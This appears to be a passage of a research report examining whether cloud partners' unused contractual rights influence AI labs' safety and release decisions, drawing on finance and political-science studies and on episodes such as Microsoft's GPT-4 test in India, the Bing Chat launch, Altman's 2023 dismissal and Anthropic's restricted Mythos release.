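Nini and colleagues also describe a study that may be the closest match to an AI lab and its cloud partner. Josh Lerner, Hilary Shane and Alexander Tsai examined 200 contracts between small biotechnology firms and the large corporations that invested in them. The corporations gained control rights after bad industry-wide news, and the small firms won them back after good news. OpenAI's history looks similar, with Microsoft giving up one exclusive right after another as OpenAI found other investors and suppliers. But the study is about who gets which rights, and doesn't show whether unused rights changed the biotechnology firms' research.

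Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried came closer to that in 2010 with a study of start-up sales. Investors usually get paid first, so founders and staff with ordinary shares may get little or nothing from a sale. Broughman and Fried found that investors sometimes gave up part of what their contract promised them so that ordinary shareholders would support the sale. Investors were more likely to do this when the board's make-up or state law gave ordinary shareholders more power to obstruct the sale.

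The investors paid this money without anyone blocking a sale, because they knew that someone could. Anyone who looked only for blocked sales would have concluded that the ordinary shareholders were powerless. However, the payments came from a single, final deal in which cash was available. A dispute between a lab and its partner about a few weeks of testing comes up in the middle of a long relationship, and the lab would more likely repay the partner with a favour that no researcher could find.

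### Threats from shareholders

Shareholders can influence a company without any special contract. Some hedge funds buy a stake in a company they consider badly run and campaign publicly for changes. In 2019, Gantchev, Gredil and Jotikasthira studied companies that the funds had not yet targeted but that were in the same industries as the targets. Those with the most reason to feel threatened improved their performance in the same areas as the targets. Their share prices rose, and they became less likely to be targeted themselves.

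If this reading is correct, the threat left little evidence of its effect, because the companies that responded best never faced a campaign. The threat also began with visible attacks on similar companies, as Friedrich's rule requires. AI labs have few such examples. If a cloud company publicly forced one lab to launch a model early, managers at other labs would probably reread their own contracts.

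A large shareholder can also threaten to push down the share price by selling. This threat is more believable when selling is easy, so in 2013 Bharath, Jayaraman and Nagar tested its effect using events that suddenly made shares easier or harder to trade. They found that these events affected the value of companies with large shareholders more than other companies' value, especially where the managers' wealth depended heavily on the share price.

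This design is strong because the shareholders' stakes stayed much the same while the force of their threat to sell changed. Anthropic's listing made it easier for Amazon and Google to sell their shares, and Anthropic's staff own a lot of stock, so both conditions are present. But Bharath and colleagues measured the value of the whole company, not its safety decisions. Managers who want to please shareholders may waste less but also rush more.

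### The poison pill that every board has

The legal scholar John Coates pointed out in 2000 that counting written rights can be badly misleading. He was writing about the poison pill, a plan that makes a hostile takeover extremely expensive. If a bidder buys more than a set share of the company, every other shareholder can buy new shares at a deep discount, which shrinks the bidder's stake. Many studies had compared companies that had adopted a pill with companies that hadn't.

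Coates objected that a board can usually adopt a poison pill at very short notice and without asking shareholders. Any bidder therefore knows that a company without a pill has nearly the same defence as a company with one.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 300 have adopted a poison pill. Without pills, 10% of the companies would receive a hostile bid in a decade, but the pill deters half of the bidders. Bidders are just as reluctant to bid for the other 700 companies, whose boards could adopt a pill overnight, so 5% of each group receives a bid. A researcher who compares the groups finds no difference and concludes that the pill doesn't matter, although it has prevented 50 bids.

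Comparing AI labs whose contracts contain a veto with labs whose contracts don't could lead to the same mistake. A lab without a veto in its contract may expect its partner to ask for one at the next renewal if the lab becomes difficult to work with, and so behave as if the veto were already there.

The comparison is limited because a board can adopt a pill on its own, whereas a cloud partner needs the lab's agreement to get a veto, and the lab will agree only if it wants something in return. Coates's argument applies better to the labs' own boards. Anthropic's directors can dismiss the chief executive whether or not any safety policy mentions it, so a list of the board's written safety powers understates what the board could do about a launch.

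### How much of this applies to AI labs

The loan studies are strong evidence that unused rights sometimes matter. Borrowers stop just short of their limits, and some cut investment when they might breach them. But loans have several features that make anticipation easy, and most of the partners' rights over AI labs lack these features.

| | Borrowers and lenders | AI labs and cloud partners |
|---|---|---|
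| Number of companies | 5,249 in Teoh's sample | A handful |
| What sets off the right | Usually a number that both sides know and check every quarter | Often a judgement; Google's revenue targets are an exception |
| Record of use | Many breaches, with known consequences | Almost none in public |
| Cost to the holder of acting | Trouble with one loan among many | Possible loss of a huge customer and of value in its own stake |
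| What the holder usually wants | Less risk | Unclear; an earlier launch or a safer one |
| What researchers measure | Investment, debt, changes of management | Testing time and releases, which labs report only in part |

The most important of these is probably a number that everyone knows, because it lets a company stay just inside the limit, for example with a debt ratio of 3.99. A lab can't do this if the limit depends on a partner's patience. On this evidence, anticipation should be strongest around Google's revenue targets and weakest around a vague right to be consulted. If the Broadcom notes set a minimum for cash or revenue, it would work much like an ordinary loan covenant.

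Labs and their partners depend on each other, which mostly points to weaker effects. Chava and Roberts found that investment fell by 1.7% of capital after a breach when the borrower had no history with its lender, but by only 0.2% when they had worked together for a long time. It fell by 2.3% with a single lender and by 0.3% with a large group of lenders. Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019, and Anthropic buys from three large cloud companies, so both labs look more like the borrowers whose lenders barely interfered.

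One of their results suggests the opposite for Anthropic. Borrowers with a lot of cash cut investment by 2.1% after a breach, against 0.2% for those with little. Chava and Roberts think lenders were restraining managers who had money to waste. A partner that considered six weeks of extra testing a waste might likewise try to restrain a lab with more than $100 billion in the bank. The retest with true covenant figures makes the main result less certain, which is a reason to be equally cautious about these comparisons within it.

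The findings from loan studies are hardest to apply to safety. Lenders can lose money when a borrower takes risks but gain little if the risks pay off, so their influence usually makes companies more careful. A cloud partner with shares in a lab also gains from fast growth, and may prefer an earlier launch. The loan studies therefore help to show whether managers respond to unused rights, but not whether the response would lengthen or shorten a lab's testing.

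The studies do suggest where to look for an effect on safety. Companies like Vishay avoid breaching their covenants by postponing discretionary spending. A lab trying to reach a revenue or cash target can't put off its minimum payments for chips, but it can put off hiring safety staff or running a second round of tests. If it did, a purely financial right would have affected safety, but none of these studies measured anything like that.

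## Did lab decisions follow what partners were expected to do?

The evidence on AI labs is much more limited than the loan data. It consists of a few episodes in which outsiders can see both a safety decision and a partner's role in it. Four are documented well enough to use: a test of an unreleased OpenAI model in India in 2022, the launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, the firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive that November, and Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model in 2026.

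In the two earliest episodes, OpenAI seems to have been more cautious than Microsoft, which reverses the usual worry about cloud partners. The two companies had agreed to review new models together. If unused rights influence decisions because companies expect objections, Microsoft should have held back.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

The companies carried out these reviews through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up the process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold was due for review before its first release or later use in a product. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced risks, sometimes with outside testers. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished product.

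On paper, this was close to a veto in favor of caution, but Microsoft called it a review process and did not explain whether a refusal would bind both companies or what would happen if one skipped the review. If both companies had to agree before the joint board could halt a release, Microsoft could have blocked any attempt to halt its own releases.

By several accounts, Microsoft skipped the safety board's review in 2022. The earliest detailed account came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, in a June 2024 New York Times report. According to the report, Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. The board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely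 toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, but later accounts match his main points. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book extract by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the test. Altman had also told them in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

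Microsoft's account of its India tests has changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. In June 2024 its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Shaw added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Microsoft afterwards confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

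Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, was retelling another publication's work, so its details deserve some caution. Microsoft's reversal of its own denial is still fairly strong evidence that the test used GPT-4. It is weaker evidence that the test lacked approval, because Microsoft seems to have confirmed only which model it used. The test also doesn't contradict Microsoft's 2023 statement that GPT-4 went through joint review, because that review could have covered the launch in early 2023 but not the test in India a few months before.

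If the accounts are right, the safety board had a right to review the model, Microsoft ignored that right, and nobody enforced it afterwards. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test too, so Microsoft's managers would have known their partner's view. They seem to have expected, correctly, that going ahead would have few consequences for them. The board's right seems to have failed to deter them because the threat of enforcement wasn't credible.

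A more mundane possibility is that Microsoft's team in India added a new model to an existing test without thinking of it as a release. Microsoft had been trying out chat features there for about two years. The agreed wording covered a "first release or downstream deployment", and it is unclear whether a small trial counts as either. The parity term that FTC staff described leaves a similar gap.

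It is harder to explain why the safety board did nothing. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power and hoped for more money. GeekWire reported on an internal email from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, which shows that in April 2022 Microsoft was already preparing to invest another $10 billion. A lab in that position has a good reason to avoid a fight over a trial in one country, as the dependence view would predict.

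But the insiders' remarks suggest inattention at least as much as fear. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Directors who could have dismissed the chief executive therefore lacked the information to respond, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss. Kokotajlo also criticized OpenAI as well as Microsoft. He thought OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down, and he called the company reckless.

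According to Piedmont Exedra, Elon Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged at the 2026 trial that Altman released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked an expert witness to assume this, so it is only an allegation. If it is true, OpenAI was no more careful about reviews than Microsoft, and the failure in India had less to do with the balance of power between the companies than with how seriously they took the process.

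### Bing Chat and OpenAI's warning

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing, with a built-in chatbot, in February 2023. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023) reports that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building the chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing* makes the stronger claim that OpenAI urged Microsoft to slow down and Microsoft ignored the advice. Both articles retell the same Wall Street Journal report, so they count as one source.

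Bing's early chatbot gave users false information, biased answers and some unhinged replies, and Microsoft soon restricted how much it could respond. Fortune (2023) reported that on 15 March, just after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on the model for five weeks. The public could therefore use GPT-4 in Microsoft's product about a month before OpenAI released it under its own name.

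This is the closest known case to the problem with Microsoft's licence, which let Microsoft make its own products from OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could decide when to put GPT-4 into ChatGPT, but that decision didn't determine when the public would first get access to the model. The case is an imperfect match because OpenAI had reportedly asked for more time but had not refused to release GPT-4.

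Microsoft has a reasonable defence. By its own account, it and OpenAI tested the model extensively for ways to misuse it, and a multidisciplinary team then repeatedly tested the product before the preview. Microsoft developed new measures against harmful and unsupported answers, gave users access gradually, and limited the length of conversations because the chatbot tended to drift in long ones. Its executives also thought that private testing had limits. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying that February, "You have to get it out and test it with people." Mehdi was probably right that long conversations with real users would expose faults that testers had missed, but companies test many products for longer even though real users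 would find missed faults in those too.

The approval Shaw described and the warning the Journal reported can both be real. Reviewers may have judged GPT-4 acceptable with certain safeguards while other OpenAI staff thought the product wasn't ready. OpenAI's reviewers may also have had doubts but approved it anyway because Microsoft was about to make its largest investment. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent Microsoft's board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. The timing fits the view that dependence on capital matters most, but it is weak evidence without a witness who says the money affected the review.

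The Journal's report suggests that OpenAI did not always give way to Microsoft on timing. OpenAI gave Microsoft a few weeks' notice before opening ChatGPT to the public in late 2022. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing, which had not yet launched, while others argued that Bing could learn from how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite the concerns.

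ChatGPT's success may have made Microsoft less patient about Bing. If so, OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT shortened GPT-4's testing more than any clause in its contract with Microsoft did.

Microsoft didn't need to threaten anyone in either episode, because it had the model and could act alone. Unlike a veto, a licence lets its holder go ahead, so the cautious party must object, enforce its objection and bear the consequences. OpenAI objected, at least informally, but went no further.

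### The board's decision to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. They relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist. In it, according to Piedmont Exedra, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the decision.

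The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Choosing who runs a lab is a safety decision whatever the motive, and directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them. Some of what these directors hadn't heard about, such as the India test, concerned safety.

Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal and no right to be consulted. If the directors had been guided by what they expected their largest investor to do, they would probably have sounded it out first or dropped the plan, but they did neither. McCauley testified that she had understood the nonprofit to be "structured to resist pressure from investors", and the directors acted accordingly on the day of the vote. The dismissal is therefore good evidence that a partner's likely anger does not always prevent a decision.

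Unlike the dismissal, the reversal came after Nadella had offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to any employees who wanted to leave. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that by 18 November Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to employ them. Hundreds of employees said they would go. Five days after the dismissal, the board, including Sutskever, voted to bring Altman back.

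Toner, who had voted for the dismissal, testified in 2026 that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, because it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible. Altman could then demand his job back in return for keeping the company together.

This effect can be strong enough to reverse a decision, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the directors value an intact OpenAI under a new chief executive at 10, Altman's return at 6, and a company that has lost most of its staff at 0. If they see a 30% chance of a mass departure, holding out is worth 7 on average, so they hold out. If Microsoft's job offer to the staff raises that chance to 80%, holding out is worth only 2, so they bring Altman back. Microsoft changes the decision by offering the staff jobs, without blocking anything.

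Sutskever's explanation supports the same conclusion, though he emphasized the turmoil after the firing rather than Microsoft. He feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his change of vote "a Hail Mary".

These accounts support the dependence view better than either of the others. Microsoft mattered because it could employ the staff and supply them with computing power, an ability that did not come from any consent right. The contracts still helped, because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology meant that people who moved could probably have continued similar work. This made its offer more attractive than one from a company that would have had to start again.

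Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other, which explains why Microsoft acted so fast. Nadella testified that Microsoft had outsourced much of its core development and was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". It couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. Nadella said a mass departure to rival companies would have been "very bad for OpenAI and for Microsoft". The CMA's view that Microsoft was influential but not the driver seems fair, because the employees' threat mattered most and Microsoft made it believable.

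The events at OpenAI in November 2023 are the closest an AI lab has come to the visible reversal that Friedrich's rule requires. Before then, OpenAI's directors could only guess what would happen if they acted against Microsoft's interests. Their successors know that Microsoft can respond within a day and that the staff may follow. If Friedrich was right, partners' wishes have influenced OpenAI more since then, mostly in decisions that never became public. The episode doesn't prove this, and a board might also draw a narrower lesson from it, such as to explain its reasons better to the staff.

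### Choosing the new directors

The settlement also replaced most of the directors, and there is much better evidence of what Microsoft wanted in this choice than in any launch. On 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman exchanged texts about possible directors with Nadella, Smith and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Microsoft had less formal say over the board that week than two years earlier, because the 2023 agreements had dropped its unused right to appoint a director.

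The unredacted thread came out during Nadella's testimony, and GeekWire published the names:

| Candidate | Reaction from Microsoft | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | A "strong, strong no" from Scott; Nadella also objected | Not in the board that Altman proposed |
| Bing Gordon, formerly on Amazon's board | Scott suggested Gordon; Nadella objected | Not in the board that Altman proposed |
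| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined the board later |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith thought him "too risky" | Joined at once and served until November 2025 |

Altman proposed a board of three: the technology executive Bret Taylor, Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had just removed him. Altman admitted to doubts about Summers but wanted to save the deal, and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella replied by asking whether he could call Summers that evening.

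That message is the most direct evidence in the four episodes of someone checking a plan against a partner's reaction. Microsoft had no right over the choice, so an unused right can't explain why Altman asked. He needed the company's support and sought its agreement before going ahead. But he had been dismissed and was trying to get his job back, with Microsoft's job offer as his main leverage. A lab's managers might not consult a partner so readily under normal circumstances.

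It is unclear how much the objections affected who was chosen. Some newspaper accounts describe Nadella as vetoing candidates, but no contract gave him a veto, and Summers was appointed despite an objection from Microsoft's president. Greene and Gordon were among more than a dozen people suggested in a brainstorm, and might not have been chosen even without the objections. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored him. Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's foundation, testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one.

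Taylor's point is correct about formal authority. Toner agreed that OpenAI technically had a say, but said the board was running out of alternatives. The board could have rejected Altman's list, but that risked prolonging a crisis that its members thought might destroy the company. But the outgoing directors did get one of their own onto the new board, which suggests that they were still bargaining and not simply accepting Altman and Microsoft's terms.

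Nadella's reasons were commercial. He objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a safety background, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

This shows no sign of an attempt to weaken safety oversight. But a partner can influence safety unintentionally if it helps choose a lab's directors and considers only whether they have business experience and no ties to rivals. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned because the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

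The new board's record is mixed. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment Team, which researched how to keep very powerful AI under control, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. At the end of that year, the company told Campbell it would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and she then left. But the new board also created the Safety and Security Committee, which has since formally delayed two models. The old board had the power to fire a chief executive and used it once, with disastrous results for itself. A committee that can ask for two more weeks may be more useful to the testers than a board that can only fire the chief executive, even if the committee's members know less about AI safety.

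A lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that AI development needs huge amounts of computing power, such as OpenAI got from Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". On this view, OpenAI depended on Microsoft partly because it chose to sell products at scale. A lab that did mainly safety research would need fewer chips and could worry less about its supplier, though it would also have less influence over how the most advanced models develop.

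Microsoft gave up its observer seat on the new board in July 2024, writing that it had seen "significant progress from the newly formed board" and no longer thought the role necessary (Fortune, 2024). It may plausibly have left because it was comfortable with the directors and had less need to watch them, or mainly to reduce the interest of regulators in the United States, the European Union and the UK, who were looking into its position in AI at the time. In either case, giving up the seat is little evidence that Microsoft lost influence.

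The witnesses all had a stake in their testimony. Microsoft was a defendant and had reason to present its role as advice, while Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the events they described. The jury never had to decide which of them to believe, and Musk has said he will appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The text messages are more reliable than the testimony because the senders wrote them during the negotiations and did not expect them to be read in court.

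### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

The last episode is the only one of the four in which a lab held back a finished model. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, after a data leak revealed its existence in March, and called it a "step change" in capabilities. The company considered models of this class too dangerous for general release because they were much better at finding weaknesses in computer systems. It gave access only to vetted partners, through an initiative called Project Glasswing.

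The full restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was releasing Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, while Mythos 5 would go only to the vetted partners who already had the preview. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing just over a week earlier. The dates alone can't rule out that the listing ended the company's caution, but Anthropic kept part of the restriction in place, and two months is also a plausible time for preparing safeguards.

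Several unused rights could have encouraged either release or caution. Google's revenue targets made withholding the strongest model financially risky, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board was a reason for caution.

The Financial Times reportedly found that trustees had encouraged the restriction. If so, they were giving advice rather than using a formal power, since the Trust has no general right to block a release. Their advice probably carries more weight than an outside expert's because they choose most of the board. But it changed the decision only if Anthropic's managers would otherwise have released the model more widely, and encouragement suggests that the managers were already leaning toward restriction.

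Anthropic has publicly described the trustees' role in general terms. When it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it called the Trust "an independent body that works to hold Anthropic to its mission". That description fits trustees who take an interest in major releases equally as well as trustees who mostly just choose directors. The company's prospectus doesn't make the role clear either. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate to leave such release decisions to the board.

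The partners may have had little to object to. Google made its $40 billion commitment in the same month that Anthropic announced the restriction, so it evidently did not see a lab that withholds a model as a bad investment. Any cloud company among the vetted partners would also have had the model before most of its competitors, and could have used it to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that defenders used Claude models to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. Cloud companies run much of that software, so they had their own reasons to want defenders to get the model first.

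The Mythos release is a poor test of whether Anthropic would defy a partner, because no partner is known to have wanted a faster launch. Anthropic did run a selective release for two months, so either it had no strict parity term, its term allowed limited trials, or the partner's cloud took part from the start.

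## Can unused power be measured?

None of these four episodes includes a formal veto by a cloud partner, and nobody has documented one elsewhere in the two labs' histories. We can infer little from this about whether the veto influences the labs. There would be no vetoes if a lab perfectly predicted its partner's objections and never proposed anything the partner would block, or if the lab's plans had nothing to do with the veto. This problem is called observational equivalence, because both explanations fit the visible record equally well.

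Years without a veto are weak evidence about whether a veto right influences a lab, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the right shapes the lab's decisions and that it has no effect. If it shapes them, the chance of a veto in five years is 5%, because the lab will occasionally misjudge what its partner will accept. If it has no effect, the chance is 1%. After five years without a veto, the probability that the right matters falls only from 50% to 49%, and after twenty years to 46%. A single veto in the first five years would raise it to 83%, which is roughly why Friedrich's rule starts from a visible reversal.

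### An old dispute about measuring power

Herbert Simon described the difficulty in his 1953 notes on observing and measuring political power. He treated influence as a one-way causal relation, in which one person's behaviour changes another's. Anticipation makes this influence hard to measure because the party that appears to lead may already have adjusted to the reaction it expects. When a lab proposes a three-week delay and its partner agrees, the lab appears to have made the decision, even if it chose three weeks only because it anticipated the partner's response.

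In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl complained that nobody had yet defined power rigorously enough to study it systematically. He proposed that one person has power over another by getting the other to do something they would not otherwise do. The political scientist Jack Nagel objected in 1968 that Dahl's detailed conditions excluded influence through anticipated reactions.

Others thought the search for such influence was hopeless. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, quotes Nelson Polsby's 1963 objection that non-events present "truly insuperable obstacles to research". Countless things don't happen, and an outsider who decides which of them matter is likely to prejudice the results. A lab that tested its model for three weeks didn't test it for six, but it also didn't test it for sixty or hire a thousand testers. A researcher needs a reason to single out the missing three weeks and blame the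 partner for them.

Polsby made one exception, for outcomes that a significant number of the people involved wanted and didn't get. Researchers can reasonably study these, especially if people openly pursued them. A written request for six weeks of testing meets that standard, but the standard isn't met if testers never asked because they had learned that three weeks was the limit.

Another critic, Wolfinger, accepted that researchers who look only at open conflict miss many exercises of power, but he thought the hidden ones were hard to confirm. If people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, someone may have exercised power over them, or the theory may be wrong.

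Lukes replied that power may be at work even where it is hard to demonstrate. But anyone who claims that power is at work must give evidence of what the weaker party would otherwise have done and how the stronger party prevented it. For a lab, that means showing that it would have tested for longer without the partner's right, and how the right affected the people who set the release date.

Lukes's main example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in American cities. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated it, while East Chicago had several steel companies. U.S. Steel seldom intervened in the debate. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing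 either way, so there was never a fight. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept the issue from coming up for years. Using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, he also found that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

This is fairly good evidence that unused power can matter, but it doesn't show which kind. Gary owed its prosperity to U.S. Steel, so its officials may simply have feared for the town's jobs, as the dependence view predicts. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it acted.

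In 1975, Nagel proposed a definition of influence that makes such claims testable in principle. A party has influence over an outcome if its preferences about that outcome help to cause it, whether or not the party acts. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, explain that Nagel built his theory around expectations to account for Friedrich's rule. In the worked example, the lab delays for three weeks because its partner dislikes delays. If the partner came to welcome them, the lab would delay for six weeks. The three-week difference measures the partner's influence, although the partner does nothing in either case.

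Nagel's definition reduces Polsby's countless non-events to a single comparison, between what the lab did and what it would have done if the partner had wanted something else. The comparison can still mislead. A rival's launch might make both the lab and its partner want to hurry, so that their wishes match without either causing the other. A lab may also cut three weeks of testing for a partner it wrongly believes to be impatient, in which case the partner's real preferences didn't cause the cut. The definition also doesn't separate the influence of a partner's veto from that of its chips, since either could be the reason the lab cares what the partner wants.

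Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, applied much the same idea in 1982 to the FTC, which later studied the AI partnerships. They pointed out that effective congressional control would make hearings on regulators rare, because agencies would avoid provoking them. The rarity of hearings therefore didn't show that Congress lacked control, as many observers had concluded. To track what Congress wanted from the FTC, they used the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, gave to the senators on the FTC's oversight subcommittee. From 1964 to 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer law, when those scores were higher.

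The FTC's choices therefore changed along with its overseers' preferences, though a shift in public opinion could have caused both changes. Open conflict came only after the subcommittee changed abruptly. Just two of its six members in 1977 had served on it the year before, and its average score fell from 57 to 26 over the next two years. The FTC had many cases under way and couldn't adjust at once, and the Senate held hostile hearings in 1979.

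A similar study of an AI lab would look for a change in what its partner wants while their contract stays the same. For example, a cloud company that starts selling a strong model of its own might no longer mind if the lab launches late. The months after such a change are also a good time to look for open disputes, because the lab may still be acting on its old expectations.

### Why AI labs are harder to study

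The terms of the labs' contracts, unlike senators' votes, often aren't public. FTC staff concealed which partnership had which term, and Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets, so researchers often can't tell which decisions a right covers.

Partners also tend to get their rights in the same deal that supplies the lab with money and compute, as in the three partnerships that FTC staff studied. To use invented figures, a right alone might cut a lab's testing by 3 days and dependence on the partner's money and compute alone might cut it by 4, while the two together cut it by 14. Seven of the 14 days would then come from the combination, and there is no correct way to divide them between the right and the dependence. To measure these effects, researchers would need labs with only the right, labs with only the dependence and labs with neither, but most of the big labs have both.

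Lukes describes a related problem, in which either of two causes would be enough on its own. If a partner's veto and a lab's need for the partner's chips would each limit testing to three weeks, removing only one of them changes nothing. A researcher who saw the result of each removal might wrongly conclude that the partner had no influence.

There are few labs to compare, and they learn from one another. Samuel and Zelditch write that people may come to expect someone to use power because they have experienced it, heard about it from others, generalised from similar people or picked up the expectation as a tradition. Anthropic's managers could learn from Altman's dismissal and return in 2023 without having worked with Microsoft. A lab without a particular right in its contracts may therefore behave like one that has it, as in Coates's argument about poison pills.

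Samuel and Zelditch also believe that as power becomes more stable, it involves fewer threats and penalties and becomes less visible. They call this an intuition based on their own observations, and built their theory to explain it. If they are right, the first months of a contract should show more disagreement than its fifth year, and a study that starts late will miss most of that disagreement.

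The models also keep changing. Testers need longer with a model that can break into computer systems than with one that can't, so if testing takes longer in 2026 than it did in 2023, the reason may have nothing to do with contracts. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a release, since labs issue small updates as well as new models.

Many safety decisions leave no public record. Outsiders may know the launch date but not the date the testers asked for. A late launch may be due to a software fault or a chip shortage rather than caution. If managers respond to a partner by running fewer tests but keep the planned date, a study of launch dates will find no effect.

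### How many releases a study would need

Suppose that researchers want to know whether a right shortens the delays before releases. In this invented example, delays vary with a standard deviation of 30 days, and the right shortens them by 10 days on average. The researchers compare releases made with the right in force with releases made without it. They want an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of releases they need in each group is roughly

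*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30 ÷ 10)² ≈ 142.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. The last bracket is the ratio of the normal variation to the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the number of releases needed.

| Standard deviation of delays | Effect of the right | Releases needed in each group (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days | 142 |
| 30 days | 20 days | 36 |
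| 30 days | 42 days | 9 |
| 10 days | 10 days | 16 |

No single contract covers anywhere near 142 major releases. A lab that released ten models a year would need about 14 years with the right and another 14 without it. Even that assumes the releases are independent, which is unlikely when the same few managers decide on all of them.

With ten releases in each group, the study would have about an 11% chance of detecting the 10-day effect, so a null result would be weak evidence against an effect. A positive result would overstate the effect, because an estimate would have to reach about 28 days, nearly three times the true effect, to pass the 5% test.

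Much of the variation in delays comes from differences between models, and researchers could remove some of it if they knew when the lab had originally planned each launch and what the testers had found. If that reduced the standard deviation to 10 days, as in the last row of the table, they would need only 16 releases in each group. But only the lab has this information, so researchers would need access to its internal records.

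### Studies that could work

Researchers could compare a lab's conduct before and after a right ends or changes. They would need both versions of the contract, the date of the change, and another lab whose terms stayed the same. Suppose one lab's average delay rises from 20 days to 32 after its partner gives up a right, while the other lab's rises from 18 to 26. The first lab's average grew by 12 days and the second's by 8, so the loss of the right might explain the 4-day difference.

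OpenAI's amended agreement of April 2026 is the best-known candidate for such a study, but it changed Microsoft's exclusivity and its payments at the same time. The slowdown of Astra that summer would also count as a longer delay, whatever the contract allowed. Such a study can also miss a real effect. If years under a right have made three weeks the normal testing time, the lab may keep to that long after the right ends. And a lab that expects a right to end may change its behaviour during the talks.

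Researchers could adapt a method from the covenant studies and compare decisions just inside and just outside a clause's scope. Suppose a parity term counts any trial with more than 100 customers as a release. If a lab runs many trials with 90 to 100 customers and almost none with 101 to 110, it is probably designing its trials around the clause. Researchers would need the clause's exact wording and a fair number of trials close to the limit. They should also check whether labs without the clause show the same pattern, because managers might choose a round number like 100 anyway. Even a clear result would show only that the clause affected the size of trials, not whether the smaller trials missed dangerous faults.

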